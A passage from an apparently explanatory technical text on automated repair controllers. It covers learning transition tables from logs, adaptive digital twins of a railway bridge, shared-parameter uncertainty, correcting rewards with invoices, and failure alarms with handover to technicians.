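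Ten failures on one fault are also weaker evidence than one failure on each of ten faults. Suppose sensors A and B are equally likely to be noisy, and down-weighting A helps only when A is the noisy one. The repair then works on 30% of first attempts and eventually fixes half of all noisy sensors. But if the controller never tries anything else, each fault in sensor B adds about 65 failures to the log, and only 1.5% of all attempts succeed.

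Counting only the first attempt on each fault avoids this distortion but slows learning. Sensors in the digital twin become noisy about every 20 seconds, so ten first attempts take more than three minutes, while ten attempts on the same fault take a fifth of a second.

Old records become misleading as equipment ages. After 1,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, a repair that suddenly stopped working would have to fail 351 times before its average dropped below 0.444. Multiplying the counts of successes and attempts by 0.98 before adding each new result can reduce this delay, because older results then count for less. The controller then switches after 15 failures, but the estimate keeps a standard error of about 5 percentage points however long the record gets.

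### Learning from a hand-made controller

Many data centers already have logs from a hand-written controller. Shani and Meek wanted to build a better controller from such logs without trying anything new on live machines. They tested the idea on a simulator.

Each session in the log starts with an error message and continues with repairs and further messages until the machine is healthy. The log does not record the actual fault. The learning program starts with rough probabilities, uses them to estimate which fault caused each session, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. It fits the model to 80% of the sessions and stops when the fit to the other 20% no longer improves. A POMDP solver then computes a policy.

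The hand-made controller in the simulation tried each repair three times before moving on to a stronger one, which cost four times as much. A repair worked 70% of the time on the fault it was designed for, more often on milder faults, and never on more serious ones. The logs contained 10,000 sessions for the smaller problems and 50,000 for the problems with eight faults. These are the average costs per session:

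| Faults | Types of message | Hand-made controller | Learned model | Model started from the true faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 220 | 172 | 168 |
| 4 | 4 | 222 | 142 | 137 |
| 8 | 4 | 29,070 | 20,592 | 15,047 |
| 8 | 8 | 28,978 | 18,303 | 15,693 |

The learned model cut costs by 20% to 37%. With eight faults and only four types of message, its costs were still 37% higher than those of the model that started from the true faults, because different faults often produced the same messages.

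Shani and Meek also tried choosing repairs without a model, by picking whichever repair had the lowest average cost after the same history. With eight faults and four messages, the cost was 52,636 per session, far higher than the hand-made controller's. That controller only moved from weaker repairs to stronger ones, so the log had no examples of a mild repair after a drastic one, and this method can't estimate the cost of a sequence that isn't in the log.

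If a repair never fixed a given fault in the log, the model still needs a probability that it will. Shani and Meek recommend the pessimistic assumption that it can't, except for calling a technician, which they assume always works. This is safe, but if the old controller never tried a repair on a fault, that repair is permanently ruled out for that fault.

They suggest running the old controller in the learned model before installing the new policy, and comparing its cost there with its cost in the log. A gap of more than 20% or so would show that the model is defective. In their tests the gap was about 3%. However, the check covers only situations that the old controller got into, and the new policy may behave differently. In the largest problem, the model predicted that the new policy would cost 17,052 per session, but it cost 18,303 in the simulator, 7% more.

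Shani and Meek point out that their simulator obeyed the model's assumptions, which a real data center wouldn't. For example, the model assumes that a repair never causes a new fault. The method also needs a reasonably good controller to learn from and may never find the best policy. They planned to test new policies on real machines, and suggested letting the controller experiment within a fixed limit on risk.

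### A bridge that updates its own table

In *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making*, Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues (2026) revise the transition table while the controller is in use. Their digital twin represents a railway bridge at Hörnefors in Sweden, but they simulated the damage, the sensor readings and the repairs. At each step, the twin can do nothing, allow only light trains, or order a minor or full repair. Whenever a train crosses, neural networks use the vibrations to estimate where the bridge is damaged and how badly. The twin then updates its table, solves for a new policy and chooses an action.

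For each action except the full repair, the table gives the chances that the damage changes by zero, one or two levels. With three outcomes, the Beta distribution becomes a Dirichlet distribution, but each observed outcome still adds 1 to its own count. The table uses the same chances for light and heavy damage, so every minor repair adds to one of the same three counts.

Those counts started at 3, 10 and 9, so the twin's initial estimate of the chance that a minor repair would reduce the damage by two levels was 41%. The true figure in the simulation was about 75%. The starting estimates for deterioration were much closer, all within about 3 percentage points of the true values. Since the starting counts add up to 22, it would take about 22 minor repairs to move the estimate halfway from 41% to 75%.

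Over 100 simulated runs of 60 steps, the twin that updated its table earned 17% more reward than the twin that kept its original table. The bridge never failed with either twin, but Varetti and colleagues warn that a fixed table could lead to failure if the starting estimates were inaccurate enough.

The neural networks identify the bridge's condition correctly about 91% of the time, but the planner treats the most likely condition as certain, so some wrong diagnoses are counted as real changes. Old counts also keep their full weight, and Varetti and colleagues leave reducing that weight to future work. The success rate of the full repair is fixed at 100%, so evidence of failed repairs cannot lower it.

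In *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference*, Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2025) gave a twin of the same bridge the option of a high-quality inspection, at a cost, when its estimate of the damage is uncertain. Inspecting before and after a repair would also give a much clearer record of whether it worked. Torzoni and colleagues consider trial and error often infeasible on real systems. Their method can in principle choose actions to learn about the transition table, but they didn't use that feature in their experiments.

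### Sharing records between repairs

When repairs are rare, it helps if records of one repair can be used to estimate the probability of another. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives a method for doing this in models where the same few unknown quantities determine many transition probabilities. The method first calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability from the data, then finds every combination of values for the unknown quantities that fits all the intervals.

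Suppose a company has three sites, and at each one a reset fixes a software fault with probability x and a hardware fault with probability y. Software causes 80% of the faults at the first site, 50% at the second and 20% at the third. The reset success rate is therefore 0.8x + 0.2y at the first site and 0.2x + 0.8y at the third. From repair records, the company estimates that the first rate is between 0.46 and 0.54 and the third is between 0.16 and 0.24. The rate at the second site is halfway between the other two, so it must lie between 0.31 and 0.39, even if nobody has tried a reset there. If x and y could differ between sites, the rate at the second site could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

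Schnitzer and colleagues compared separate intervals with shared parameters on the same 100,000 simulated runs. In one task, a rover on Mars receives commands over unreliable satellite links. Separate intervals bounded the best policy's success probability only between 0 and 0.80, while shared parameters narrowed the range to between 0.49 and 0.52.

These guarantees hold only if the assumed structure is right, and the data can sometimes show that it isn't. If records from the second site put its success rate between 0.55 and 0.65, no values of x and y would fit all three sites. Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty set like this as evidence against the model. A smaller structural error could go unnoticed and produce a narrow range that excludes the true value.

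In the digital twin, the two sensor repairs have the same assumed probability, so a designer might pool their records. If sensor B is always the noisy one, each failure of the repair for sensor A would then lower both estimates equally. The repair for sensor A would still rank first because its reward is higher, and the controller would never switch to the repair for sensor B.

### Correcting the rewards

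Repair outcomes can't correct the reward table, because they show whether a machine recovered but not what the recovery was worth. The 18 maintenance models that Lutz and colleagues used differ only in their costs, so repair outcomes wouldn't help to tell them apart, however many were collected. A few invoices would help, because they record costs.

An average cost estimated from invoices has sampling error, just as a repair probability estimated from repair counts does. In the two-state machine, resetting becomes the better choice once a replacement costs more than about $1,130. Suppose ten invoices average $1,200 with a standard deviation of $200. The standard error is $63, so the true average could easily be below $1,130. With 40 invoices and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would be $32, and the evidence for changing the policy would be much stronger.

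Other rewards have no recorded price. For the bridge, Varetti and colleagues say that designers can take real costs from the price lists of agencies and contractors, but these lists don't measure how much the public minds a closed line. The system's operators can compare whole runs and say which they prefer, as in the reward-repair research described earlier.

They can also review single decisions. Suppose an engineer sees the digital twin down-weight a noisy sensor and says it should have increased the filtering instead. If the repair table is right, filtering is the best choice only if its reward is above 0.80, twice the current value. But the engineer may accept the rewards and think the two down-weighting repairs work less than about 19% of the time, which would also make filtering the best choice. The reviewer has to ask the engineer for the reason before changing either table.

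### Alarms and handover

A controller doesn't need to relearn its table to notice that a repair is failing. The simplest check compares the observed success rate with the assumed one. Suppose a repair should work 60% of the time, and the controller raises an alarm if it succeeds 7 times or fewer in 20 attempts on separate faults:

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 44% | 27% |
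| 30% | 77% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% |

This alarm often misses a repair whose success rate has dropped just below the switching point, but using that repair loses very little. It almost always detects a repair that hardly ever works, and those repairs cause the large losses.

A limit on consecutive failures reacts faster. A repair that works 60% of the time fails five times in a row on about 1% of faults. If the digital twin's baseline matrix is right, the twin has about 4,300 noisy periods a day, so a limit of five would produce 44 false alarms a day. A limit of ten would produce one about every two days and would still stop a useless repair within a fifth of a second. On a machine that breaks down once a month, a limit of three would produce one false alarm every 16 months.

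Neither check helps much when a controller wrongly believes that it has succeeded. The POMDP controller may stop after two useless attempts because each produced a "nominal" label. To catch this, someone has to inspect a sample of the apparent successes. According to the tables, about 11% of sensors should still be noisy after two attempts that each produced a "nominal" label. If the tables are right, inspecting ten such sensors would turn up five or more noisy ones in only about one sample in 400.

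After an alarm, the controller needs another action to take. *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems*, by Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues, describes a Microsoft service that keeps a state for each machine, such as "probation" or "rebooted once", and calls a person when a machine is dead.

Shani and Meek model calling a technician as an action, so the planner can decide when to do it. They take the typical wait for a technician, two weeks (336 hours), from Isard's *Autopilot*, an account of Microsoft's data-center management system. A reinstallation takes about two hours. If only downtime matters, one more reinstallation is worth trying as long as its chance of success is above 2/336, or 0.6%.

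How soon the chance falls that low depends on why repairs fail. In the earlier reset example, 80% of faults are software faults, which a reinstallation clears 60% of the time, and the other 20% are faults it never clears. With that mix, the next attempt has a 1.0% chance of working after six failures and 0.4% after seven, so the controller should call the technician after seven failures, or 14 hours. A controller that treated every attempt as an independent trial and updated a Beta(6, 4) prior would keep reinstalling until nearly 1,000 attempts had failed.

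The technician who opens the machine usually finds out what was wrong, which the controller could only infer. If the technician records the fault in the log, the earlier repair attempts become clear evidence about which repairs work on it.
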